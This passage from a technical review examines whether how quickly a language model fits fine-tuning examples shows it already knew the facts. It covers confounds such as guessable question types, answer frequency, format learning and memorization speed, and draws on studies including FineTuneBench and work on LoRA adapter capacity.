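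In one run, Palit and colleagues taught the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. In another, they used real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. The model learned the product facts faster. They attribute this to a product's type, which narrows down who might have made it. A car, for instance, almost certainly comes from a carmaker. They studied only one pretrained model and point out that the two kinds of facts also differ in other ways. Even so, the result is a problem for the speed test, because the facts the model learned faster were just as new to it as the others.

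Missing attention circuits could also delay learning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. The models' performance plateaued before they acquired precise knowledge of individuals, and during the plateau they formed the attention circuits that support recall. When the researchers gave a model attention patterns from an already trained one, the plateau disappeared. This is strong evidence that missing attention circuits caused the delay in these small models.

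A pretrained model already has circuits for recalling facts, so the same explanation doesn't apply to slow fitting in fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable when they fine-tuned their models on new people. However, the models began with confident wrong answers about those people, so the new facts started with a strongly negative margin.

### Comparing the weight changes

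If the model learns the same thing from every Known example but needs a separate change for each new fact, training on the two groups might alter its weights differently. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted questions about places into five groups by how often the pretrained model completed them correctly. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each group separately for one epoch.

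The weight changes were about equally concentrated however well the model had known the facts. With 1,920 training examples, the 1 percent of parameters that changed most accounted for 70.6 to 70.9 percent of the total change in every group. But after training on facts the model never got right, resetting the 40 percent of parameters that had changed most raised average accuracy on test questions about places from 45.0 to 55.4 percent. After training on the best-known facts, the largest gain from any such reset was 3.4 percentage points. Training on unknown facts had evidently caused more changes that lowered accuracy.

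This neither confirms nor refutes the shared-lesson idea. Two sets of updates can be equally concentrated and still point in very different directions. One epoch was probably also too short for the model to fit most of the unknown facts, so training may not yet have made many of the changes needed to store them.

Researchers could test the idea more directly by computing the gradient of each example's margin before training. They would then compare the average overlap between the gradients of Known examples with the average for Unknown examples, using the same types of question for both groups. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Random projections can compress the gradients enough to store thousands of them while roughly preserving their overlaps. A higher overlap among Known examples would support a difference in rate. If the overlaps were equal, the head start would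 be the more likely explanation.

### Whether speed adds anything to the starting probability

Speed could be most useful for hidden facts, which the model holds but almost never outputs. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 Known examples that start at a probability of 0.1 and overlap with each other by 0.01. Add two facts that both start at 0.0001. The model already holds one of them, which overlaps with each Known example by 0.01. The other is new and overlaps with no other example. A forward pass gives both facts the same probability. In a numerical solution of the equations, the hidden fact reaches a probability of 0.5 after about 4.5/η and the new one after 10.2/η.

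The hidden fact does not get the full elevenfold boost because the Known examples stop helping once the model has fitted them. They reach even odds at 0.28/η, and their effect on the hidden fact fades soon afterwards. Hidden facts should therefore tend to be fitted more slowly than Known examples but faster than new ones, which makes them harder to identify than if they were fitted as fast as Known examples.

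There is some evidence that training on one set of facts can improve recall of others. In the OLMo experiment, recall of pretraining facts that were absent from the fine-tuning data first rose slightly, but a large drop soon followed. Palit and colleagues attribute the rise to the model learning to favour answers over other ways of continuing the text, which corrected cases where it had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers.

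A forward pass with a better prompt might capture much of the same information as fitting speed. Solved examples in the prompt teach the model the answer format without changing any weights. If they raise the probability of the hidden fact and not the new one, researchers can distinguish the two before training starts. Researchers who want to show that fitting speed adds information should compare it with this stronger baseline, since prompting with only the question may make the starting probability look less informative than it is.

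In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's regression, terms with more disease annotations were faster to fit even after adjusting for latent knowledge, which seems to show that speed depends on more than the starting probability. But the adjustment used only a yes-or-no label based on fifty samples, so annotation count may only reflect differences in starting probability that the label missed. A fact with a starting probability of 0.01 has about a 60 percent chance of getting the same "no" as a fact at 0.000001, yet with equal rates the head-start formula gives fitting times of 5.6/c and 14.8/c.

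Replacing the yes-or-no label with the exact starting log-probability and the margin over the strongest competing answer would test this. If annotation count still predicted speed, the model would be learning more per update on some facts than on others. That difference could come from hidden knowledge, or from patterns like those that helped OLMo learn who made each product.

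## Other reasons an example is fitted fast or slowly

A model can fit a fact early without having known it, as OLMo 2 did with the makers of unfamiliar products. It can also know a fact and still be slow to fit the answer in the training set. Researchers can check for most causes of these mismatches, but rapid memorization needs separate tests.

### Answers the model can guess

Some types of question are much easier to guess than others. These are the shares of HighlyKnown and Unknown examples for six of the twelve types that Gekhman and colleagues labelled:

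| Question | HighlyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which country was X created in? | 71% | 9% |
| What is the capital of X? | 61% | 8% |
| Which country is X located in? | 56% | 5% |
| Where is X located? | 7% | 40% |
| Where was X born? | 5% | 53% |
| Where was X educated? | 3% | 54% |

Suppose a model fits every question about which country something is in by epoch 2, because there are few countries, and every birthplace question in epoch 8. Fitting speed then depends on the type of question, not on whether the model already knew the fact. If researchers pooled the two types and classed a fact as known when the model fitted it by epoch 5, they would still flag 67 percent of the Known facts and 8 percent of the Unknown ones. If they kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, they would flag 92 percent of the HighlyKnown ones.

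The problem is smaller but still serious with all twelve types. Ranking the questions only by how often the model knows facts of their type gives an AUC of 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. A speed test could therefore score 0.72 without measuring anything about individual facts.

Researchers should therefore compare each fact only with others of the same type. In a Cox model they can do this by giving every type of question, r, its own baseline hazard:

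h(t) = h₀ᵣ(t) × exp(βx)

Here x is 1 for Known facts and 0 for Unknown ones, so β measures how much faster the model fits Known facts than Unknown facts of the same type. Gekhman and colleagues avoided the problem by building each training set with the same proportion of Unknown facts in every question type, so the mix of types can't explain the gap they found.

Comparing within a type does not stop the model from using clues in the subject's name. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, give the example that someone born in China is more likely to be called Chen. They analyse a one-layer transformer that stores, for each token, how strongly it supports each possible answer. Such a model could get the birthplace of a person it has never seen right because it learned about other people with the same surname.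 *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates exact recall from guesswork and from heuristics, which include biases due to a person's name or the wording of the prompt.

One check is to ask the pretrained model where an invented person with the same surname was born. If it gives "China" about the same probability for an invented Chen as for the real one, then fitting the real Chen's birthplace early is weak evidence that the model already knew it.

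### What the other examples teach

Examples whose answer is common in the training set are fitted faster. When Zucchet and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, the models first learned how common each answer was, and only later which answer belonged to which person. They call the average loss after the first stage the no-knowledge baseline. It equals the entropy of the answers, −Σ q(a) log q(a), where q(a) is the share of examples with answer a.

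For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 questions about countries, where the answer is the United States for 400 and the other 600 are split evenly among 60 countries. A model that has learned only these shares will answer "United States" every time, so it will fit 400 examples without knowing any of the facts. Its loss will be 0.92 on the American examples and 4.61 on the rest, for an average of 3.13. Researchers can correct for this by comparing each example's loss with −log q(a), where q(a) is the share of examples with that answer. The loss on an American example should fall well below 0.92 before it counts as evidence of knowledge about that subject.

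Two other studies suggest that common answers can spread in real fine-tuning. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct new facts and found that it drifted towards a few overrepresented answers when the training data favoured certain entities. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, used 1,320 short texts to show that a model may apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. The probability of key words before training predicted the size of this effect. If the effect carries over to training questions, a model could fit one example partly because it has just learned another with the same answer.

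Near-duplicates have a more direct effect, because a fact that appears in two wordings gets twice as many updates per epoch. Pletenev and colleagues found that adding paraphrases made their model fit new facts in fewer epochs. Duplicates can be hard to spot. In EntityQuestions, for example, two relations both use the question "Where is X located?", and a subject called Bruce Smith appears once with his occupation and once with his birthplace. Gekhman and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with their test set, but researchers studying speed also need to look for overlaps within the training set. If removing them is impractical, researchers can count how many times the model has trained on each fact and use that count instead of epochs.

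### Format and length

Losses can also fall sharply at the start because the model is learning the answer format. Suppose a pretrained model begins nine out of ten answers with "The" or "It", while every target is a name alone. Once the model learns to begin with a name, the probability of each name rises about tenfold. The loss falls by 2.3 whether the right name went from 0.05 to 0.5 or from 0.00001 to 0.0001. A measure based on the fall in loss would therefore give both facts the same score, although the first may now be fitted and the second is still far from it.

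When loss falls because the model is learning the format, it falls by a similar amount on questions the model has not trained on yet. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average fall on those questions from the fall on each example. They could also teach the format first with a separate set of Known examples and start recording only when the loss on untrained questions stops falling.

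Short answers have an advantage under any measure that requires the whole answer to be right. If a model has an 80 percent chance of having learned each token by a given epoch, and the tokens are independent, it will have fitted 80 percent of one-token answers, 51 percent of three-token answers and 33 percent of five-token answers. Real tokens are not independent, since "County" is easy to predict after "Hubbard", but the difference can still be large. Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on one biography for each invented person. On the training text, it got the first token of an answer right 96 percent of the time, but the exact answer only 9 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore compare answers of similar length, counted in the model's tokens.

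### Known facts that are slow to fit

A model may know a fact but word it differently from the training set. If it answers "NYC" 90 percent of the time and "New York City" 1 percent of the time, training towards "New York City" starts from a probability of 0.01. When all the targets share a style, the model soon learns it as part of the format, but it has no other examples from which to learn a wording that appears only once.

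The target may also be more or less specific than the model's answer. The expected answer to "Where is X located?" is an administrative area such as a county, but a model that has learned only the state will usually give the state. This may be one reason so few of these questions are HighlyKnown compared with questions about countries, although the two types also cover different places. Some questions have several right answers, for instance when a person has more than one child. Gekhman and colleagues removed these questions, which made up about 4 percent of the data. Pletenev and colleagues accepted any response that contained the answer or a listed alias. Either step helps, and researchers can also rewrite a target to match the model's wording when the two mean the same thing.

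Contradictions are harder to judge. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, fine-tuned five commercial models of the time on new facts and on updates to old ones. For the code updates, they chose functions and classes from a Python library that a model could already name, then gave them invented names. For the medical updates, they used revised guidelines that the model did not already follow. Both sets of new facts, recent news and invented people, were absent from the models' earlier training. The three OpenAI models scored as follows:

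| Facts | Training questions | Reworded or applied questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent news (new) | 100% | 56–98% |
| Invented people (new) | 91–100% | 19–89% |
| Renamed code (updated) | 94–100% | 6–18% |
| Medical guidelines (updated) | 60–96% | 30–54% |

In the study's best-known result, models averaged 37 percent on new facts and 19 percent on updated ones. Those averages come from the reworded and applied questions, so they measure how well the models could use the facts, not how fast they fitted them. On the training questions, the OpenAI models learned nearly all the new code names even though they already knew the old ones. Wu and colleagues also stopped training on updates after 20 epochs, compared with 30 for new facts, because performance levelled off sooner. These results don't support the idea that a contradiction always slows fitting. The medical updates were harder to fit, but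 they differ from the code names in too many ways to show why.

The two Google models in the study, both versions of Gemini 1.5, hardly fitted anything. They got at most 6 percent of the training questions about new facts right after as many as 30 epochs, and usually replied that there was no known person of that name when asked about the invented people. Wu and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to refuse. A habit like this could delay known and new facts alike, so researchers should record what the model says while it is still getting an answer wrong. (Google's service also revealed little about its training method, which makes the failure hard to diagnose.)

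A model can also fit a target slowly because it initially gives that target a very low probability. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on sequences of random tokens that each carried 704 bits of information. Before training, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode each sequence, because it gave higher probability to ordinary text. Training had to remove this excess before the adapter could store anything measurable. If invented facts with random strings as answers are used to set a cut-off, the model may fit them more slowly than real new facts, and the cut-off will then wrongly class too many new facts as already known.

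Wrong targets are often fitted slowly for the same reason as contradictions, whether they come from a careless annotator, a weak supervisor or an outdated source. Two targets may also contradict each other, as when the same question appears twice with different answers. The model then does best by giving each answer a probability of 0.5, and neither loss can stay below 0.69 without the other rising above it. Greedy decoding can match only one target at a time, so an answer that keeps switching between the two is a sign of such a conflict.

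### Examples that stay unlearned

A model still gets some training examples wrong when fine-tuning ends, even though it may have known something about them beforehand. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied these failures in ten datasets. After fine-tuning, they turned each training example into a multiple-choice question and asked the model five times. They counted an example as unlearned if all five answers were wrong. On average, 15.3 percent of examples were unlearned.

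They then looked for the causes:

| Cause | Share of unlearned examples |
|---|---|
| The pretrained model lacked the knowledge | 18.7% |
| Later training overwrote earlier examples | 17.4% |
| Too little training | 14.6% |
| Contradictions within the training data | 14.1% |
| Conflict with what the model had learned before | 13.2% |

The stated causes account for 78 percent of the unlearned examples, leaving 22 percent unexplained. Missing knowledge accounts for fewer than one in five. In another 13 percent, the model favoured a different answer, so the target was also new to it in a sense. Even so, failure to learn an example is poor evidence that the model did not know it.

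The categories are rough. One of the study's measures counts a fact as known only if the pretrained model gets it right more than 80 percent of the time, so a fact it gets right 70 percent of the time would count as unknown. The multiple-choice test also measures something different from fitting, since a model might reproduce its target word for word and still choose the wrong option. A model that guessed independently among four options would be right at least once in five tries 76 percent of the time, so most of the examples it guessed at would count as learned.

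On four specialist datasets, training for 10 epochs instead of 2 raised the share of examples that the models learned by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, from between 62 and 68 percent. When Xue and colleagues continued pretraining on background documents before fine-tuning, the share rose to between 80 and 84 percent. They say they avoided using the content of the unlearned examples, so the result suggests that a model can learn a fact more easily once it knows the surrounding subject. Some of the documents they collected may still have contained the answers.

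This seems to conflict with the PaLM experiment, in which the model eventually fitted every example. But that model trained for 50 epochs on short answers, and the researchers tested whether it could reproduce them. The two studies disagree mainly about what counts as learning.

### How training settings change speed

The gradient equations suggest how much one epoch of training can differ between runs. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η and batch size B, an example's own updates change its margin by an amount proportional to η/B per epoch. The other N − 1 examples add a change proportional to (N − 1)η/B times their average gradient overlap with the example.

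By this rough measure, an example's own push per epoch was 40 times as large in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment as in the PaLM one. For the same average overlap, the push from the other examples was 104 times as large. These figures are only illustrative, because most real training uses optimizers that rescale the updates. They suggest that the ranking of examples can change with dataset size, because examples that have something in common get more help from a larger dataset.

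The broad order of learning is more robust. Gekhman and colleagues reached the same conclusions with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower. The gap between Known and Unknown examples also appeared in every mix of the two they tried. Zucchet and colleagues' models learned the overall distribution of answers before individual facts across a range of learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes.

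The mix can still change the size of the gap a great deal. Pletenev and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters for 10 epochs on 3,000 Unknown facts, with or without HighlyKnown facts:

| HighlyKnown facts added per Unknown fact | Unknown facts correct after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 92% |
| 10 | 48% |

The model trained on each Unknown fact equally often in all three runs, so the number of repetitions does not explain the fall. Limited adapter capacity does not explain it either. The adapter had about 1.8 million trainable parameters, calculated from Llama's published dimensions. It could hold about 3.5 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, the low end of what Tan and colleagues measured for similar adapters, while 3,000 facts of 30 bits each would need 90,000. The updates for Known facts may have interfered with the new ones, but the experiment did not test this. Whatever the cause,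 a cut-off chosen on one mix could fail badly on another.

An adapter's position in the model affects how much it stores, as does its rank. Tan and colleagues put adapters of nearly equal size on different parts of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. At a learning rate of 0.001, the feed-forward adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53. At 0.003, the feed-forward adapter stored 2.29 and the attention adapter stored nothing. The effect of raising the learning rate can therefore depend on where the adapter is. In their smaller model, storage also grew slightly faster than rank, so a low-rank adapter may store fewer new facts than its parameter count suggests.

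Depending on the order of the examples, a fact can look easy just because the model saw it recently. Xue and colleagues trained models to summarize news articles and scored the summaries by their overlap with the reference text (ROUGE-L, from 0 to 1). The score was 0.41 for the first tenth of the training data and 0.61 for the last tenth. After they shuffled the data and repeated examples from sets on which accuracy had dropped, the scores were 0.53 and 0.60.

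Comparisons between examples of the same type in the same run remain the safest. The order in which Known and Unknown examples are fitted is, on average, the same across settings, but epoch counts, cut-offs and error rates vary. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with adapters. Their measurements were 14 to 34 percent lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000, but the adapters ranked in the same order at every length of training.

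They ranked adapters, though, and rankings of individual examples may be less stable. Before using rankings from two settings, researchers should train on the same labelled examples in both and check how well the ranks agree within each type of question.

### Confounds and controls

| Possible cause | Effect on speed | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily guessed type of question | New facts look known | Speed differs more by type than by label | Compare within a type, with equal shares of Unknown examples |
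| Clues in the name | New facts look known | The model gives the same answer for an invented person with a similar name | Compare the probabilities for the real and invented names |
| Common answer in the training set | New facts look known | The model gives that answer to many other questions | Compare the loss with −log q(a) |
| Near-duplicates | New facts look known | Fast examples share a subject | Remove duplicates or count updates per fact |
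| Short answer | New facts look known | Speed follows the number of tokens | Compare answers of similar length |
| Learning the format | All losses fall early | Losses also fall on untrained questions | Teach the format first or subtract the shared fall |
| Different wording or level of detail | Known facts look new | The model's own answer is also right | Accept aliases or rewrite the target |
| Contradiction with earlier knowledge | Target may be slow to fit | One wrong answer has a high probability before training | Record that probability and analyse these examples separately |
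| Wrong or conflicting targets | Known facts look new | The answer keeps switching, or reliable sources disagree with the target | Check sources and search for similar questions |
| Habit of refusing | All facts look new | The model refuses or denies that the subject exists | Record wrong answers and train the habit away first |
| Order of examples | Recent examples look easier | Speed follows position in the data | Reshuffle every epoch and average several runs |
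| Learning rate, batch size, adapter or mix of examples | Every speed may change | Labelled examples change speed too | Put labelled examples in the same run and set a new cut-off |

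## Telling memorization from the use of earlier knowledge

Fitting speed can distinguish known facts from new ones only if the model is slow to memorize. If it can memorize a new answer after one or two exposures, it will fit new facts about as early as known ones, so an early fit will be little evidence that it already knew the answer.

Under the head-start formula, two answers can be fitted at different times but get the same recorded speed. The earlier pair of answers had starting probabilities of 0.1 and 0.0001. If the rate, c, is 1 per epoch and fitting is checked at the end of each epoch, the first answer is recorded as fitted at epoch 4 and the second at epoch 11. If c is 12, they are fitted after 0.26 and 0.85 epochs, so both are recorded as fitted at epoch 1. Extra checks within the epoch may not help much, because the model trains on each example once per epoch and most of the change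 may come in that one update. A lower learning rate would make the difference measurable again.

### Larger models memorize faster

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence that larger models need fewer exposures to memorize their training data. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of text. A token counted as memorized if it was the model's top prediction from the text before it. The number of times a model had to see each example before it had memorized 90% of the data fell steadily as model size rose, even when all the models used the same learning rate. Size made little difference to the number needed to memorize 40%.

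A 355-million-parameter model memorized nouns and numbers noticeably faster than verbs and adjectives. This complicates the speed test because the answers to factual questions are mostly names and numbers, which a model may fit quickly even if it hadn't learned them earlier.

Tirumala and colleagues' measure also counts tokens that any good model of English would predict, so larger models may do better on it partly because they know the language better. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, removed this advantage by training small models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each. The larger ones still needed fewer exposures to memorize the strings.

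The models also memorized faster with practice. Nguyen and colleagues made the kth most common string appear with a frequency proportional to 1/k. In 12-layer models, the number of exposures needed to memorize a string fell roughly as k^(−0.7), so the hundredth string needed about 1/25 as many exposures as the most common one. The models usually learned rarer strings later, so they had evidently become better at memorizing by then. To check this, the researchers replaced all the strings partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new strings after a single exposure.

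The model's stored knowledge couldn't help it predict those strings, so its speed came entirely from practice at memorizing. Pretrained language models have had a lot of that practice. If the effect carries over to fine-tuning, a model might also fit new facts faster late in a run than early on.

Estimates for ordinary text support the same conclusion. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 exposures to recall much of a passage word for word, one with 3 billion needed about 32, and one with 8 billion about 16. By extrapolation, the paper suggests that a model with 70 billion parameters might need only 2 or 3, though a power law fitted to the 1-billion and 8-billion figures gives nearly 4. A short answer should need fewer exposures than a passage of text.

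The learning rate also affects how fast a model memorizes. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked maths problems at several rates. At 0.000002, the model still got fewer than 70 percent of the training problems right after ten epochs. It memorized faster at 0.0002 than at 0.00005. Low rates only delayed memorization. At 0.00002, 20 epochs were enough to produce what they call over-memorization, in which a model gives very low probability to the reference solutions of new problems but still gets most of the final answers right.

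No study seems to have measured how the gap in fitting speed between Known and Unknown facts changes with model size. Kaplan and colleagues come closest, with training curves for Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but they do not compare the gaps. A larger model knows more, so the facts still unknown to it are likely to be more obscure. To make the comparison fair, researchers could use facts that every size of model knows well as the Known group and invented facts as the Unknown group.

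### Fast fitting can go with memorization

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, found that the sequences a model learns fast are often the ones it ends up memorizing, so speed alone does not distinguish memorization from the use of earlier knowledge.

One study fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million sequences of 128 tokens. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. Sequences that the pretrained model could already reproduce were excluded. Memorization was rare. Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose training text is public, memorized from 0.015 percent of sequences in web text to 4.6 percent in emails. In Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the rate by about 2.5 for chat conversations, 2.7 for code and 6.8 for web text.

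Borkar and colleagues also measured a kind of fitting speed. Starting from the pretrained model, they took one training step on a sequence, recorded how far its loss fell, and discarded the step. They compared each sequence only with others whose starting loss was within about 10 percent of its own. For code, mathematics, web text and books, 39 to 78 percent of the memorized sequences were in the fastest quarter of their comparison group, and 1 to 10 percent were in the slowest quarter.

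The fast sequences also had more in common with the pretraining text. For Pythia, the researchers counted how often the eight-token runs in each continuation appeared there. These are the median counts:

| Data | Fastest quarter | Middle half | Slowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 637 | 223 | 114 |
| Emails | about 1,300 | 595 | 467 |
| Mathematics | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| Web text | 6 | 4 | 3 |
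| Books | 116 | 113 | 113 |

This is some of the best evidence that fitting speed contains information about pretraining beyond the starting probability, because the comparison groups had similar starting losses. But the shared eight-token runs may be stock phrases or standard code rather than facts, and the differences are small except in code and emails.

Among sequences that the model learned in a similar way, those it memorized usually shared far more text with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In the fastest group of mathematics sequences, memorized sequences had a median of about 4,700 shared runs of text, compared with 35 for the others. So a model can fit an example quickly partly because of what it learned in pretraining and still copy it word for word. Researchers need to ask both whether earlier knowledge helped and whether the result is usable.

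### How much an adapter can store

One might hope that a small LoRA adapter would have no room for new facts, so that anything it fitted must come from the frozen model. Tan and colleagues measured how much adapters can hold. If a sequence x is drawn at random from a known distribution Q, the number of bits memorized is

m(x) = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) − ℓ(x))

where ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x) is the number of bits needed to encode x using the trained model's probabilities. If a random sequence carries 704 bits and the trained model can encode it in 200, the model has memorized 504 bits.

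On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. A rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 80 million bits, enough for more than 2.6 million facts of 30 bits each. Capacity becomes a limit only in extremely small models. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained models from scratch on fifty statements about capital cities. A model with about 1,900 parameters learned 8 percent of the statements, and one with about 6,200 learned all of them.

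Having room for a fact does not mean storing it quickly. Tan and colleagues hid random codes among other training examples and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 0.5B for three passes with a rank-4 adapter:

| Code | Exposures | Bits stored | Typical probability of the right code afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 12 | 5.4 of 6.6 | 1 in 2.3 |
| Eight digits | 3 | 4.5 of 26.4 | 1 in 3.9 million |
| Eight digits | 12 | 18.9 of 26.4 | 1 in 180 |
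| Eight digits | 48 | 23.8 of 26.4 | 1 in 6 |

The last column follows from the average number of bits still missing. This small model was far from memorizing an eight-digit code in three exposures, so a speed test could still have worked. Two-digit codes would have left much less time to see a difference.

Tan and colleagues also trained the same adapter with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers and learns from rewards for correct ones. The adapter stored none of the codes, because the model almost never sampled them. This training can strengthen only answers the model already produces, so it is a natural way to elicit knowledge without adding any. But as a test, it would find little that repeated sampling would miss, and it would also reward lucky guesses.

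Another option is to fine-tune with a method that can store very little. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains a few vectors placed before the question. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorization rises markedly with model size under full fine-tuning and LoRA but stays low under prompt-based methods. In Tan and colleagues' small model, 190 trained vectors stored about 7,000 bits, enough for roughly 230 facts of 30 bits each. If a similar limit held in a larger model, prompt tuning on 10,000 new facts could fit only about 2 percent of them, but it might still bring out facts the model already knew. Nobody appears to have tried this on labelled facts, although attention-only training separated Known from Unknown facts well in one small model.

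### A million invented facts

Kaplan and colleagues tested how many arbitrary facts a model can learn, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 of their invented places. The places had either plausible names such as Bergadena or random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. In every case the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90 percent of the Known training questions correctly. Therefore, even when a model fits a huge dataset completely, this is not evidence that it already knew the facts.

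After training on a million name-like places, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions outside the training set was 39 percentage points below its peak. After training on random identifiers, it fell by only 0 to 4 points, regardless of the number of facts.

To see whether the degree of resemblance mattered, the researchers replaced one or two tokens of each name-like name with pieces of random identifiers. They trained on 10,000 facts of each kind and measured how similar the model's representations of the invented places were to those of real cities before training:

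| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model's factual memory as a matrix W that links a vector for each subject, its key k, to a vector u for each answer. The score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀ W k_x. One training step on new subject j with answer a changes the score of y for an old subject h by

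η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū_j⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū_j is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current predictions, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of entry-by-entry products. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece thus raises the score of Greece for Milan as well, in proportion to how similar the two keys are. The model loses an old fact when a rival answer overtakes the right one. This becomes more likely as the new facts grow in number and overlap, and less likely the larger the old answer's margin was.

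The theory predicts the order of the four conditions correctly, but it does not fit the measured similarities quantitatively. In the theory, interference grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old fact. A million identifiers at a similarity of 0.45 should therefore do more damage than 10,000 name-like places at 0.71, but they did less. Perhaps some of the similarity is common to all subjects and does no harm. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative.

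Damage to old facts may be informative when fitting speed is not, because it can show that training stored something close to what the model already knew. But the absence of damage proves little, as the identifiers and self-distillation both show. Damage is not conclusive either, because training only on WeaklyKnown facts also caused it.

These results describe whole training sets. To test a single example, researchers could borrow Borkar and colleagues' method. They would take one training step on the example, measure how the model's answers to related known questions change, and then discard the step. This would show whether the step interferes with nearby facts, but the method would first need testing on labelled examples.

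### Accuracy before memorization

Maths problems offer a more direct way to tell copying from skill, because a model that can solve a problem will often write a correct solution that differs from the one in the training set. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure on this difference.

Two values are recorded for every training problem after each epoch. Acc is the share of sampled solutions that reach the right final answer. Perp is the model's perplexity on the target solution, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity near 1 means the model would reproduce the target almost word for word.

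The model has memorized a problem when its perplexity is below a threshold, p. (The paper's sentence defining this has the inequality reversed, but its formula is right.) Masked accuracy equals ordinary accuracy until then and zero while the problem is memorized:

MaskedAcc = Acc × 1[Perp > p]

The term 1[Perp > p] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Pre-memorization accuracy after epoch m is the best masked accuracy so far, capped at the current accuracy:

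PreMemAcc(m) = min{ max MaskedAcc(m′) for m′ ≤ m, Acc(m) }

In this invented example, p is 1.5:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A: perplexity | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Problem A: accuracy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Problem A: masked accuracy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem B: perplexity | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Problem B: accuracy | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
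| Problem B: masked accuracy | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

For A, the best masked accuracy is 0.7 and the final accuracy is 1.0, so the score is 0.7. B's score is 0.1. The model memorized both solutions at epoch 4 and ended with perfect accuracy on each, so a measure based on the loss would be nearly the same for the two problems. But before memorizing the solutions, the model could usually solve A and could seldom solve B. The cap matters only when accuracy later drops. For example, if A had ended at 0.5, its score would be 0.5.

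Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs and the amount of data. The average pre-memorization accuracy on the training problems closely matched accuracy on the test problems, with an R² of 0.94 for Llama and 0.97 for Gemma on GSM8K, and 0.95 and 0.88 on MATH. Ordinary training accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly, since several models reached nearly 100 percent in training but had very different test accuracies.

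Kang and colleagues set the threshold p to the value that best predicted test accuracy. One to three training runs were enough to find a value that also worked for other runs with the same model and dataset. The learning rates varied by a factor of a thousand, which spread out the test results and made a high R² easier to get.

They also tested individual examples by adding "First" or "We know that" to the end of the prompt after training, so that the model had to begin its solution differently from the target. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the unaltered training problems. It fell when the words were added, and much further on problems with low pre-memorization accuracy. The model had evidently learned the solutions to those problems largely as fixed text.

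Ruan and colleagues used longer openings on test problems and found a smaller effect. A model trained for three epochs fell from 75.6 percent to an average of 74.1 percent, while one trained for ten fell from 76.4 to 72.4. This compares whole models, so it can't show which examples either model had memorized.

A high pre-memorization score shows that the model could solve a problem without copying, but it doesn't show when the model learned to. Fine-tuning on other problems may have taught it the method. To show that the ability came from pretraining, researchers would also have to sample solutions from the pretrained model, ideally with solved examples in the prompt.

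### Why short answers need other tests

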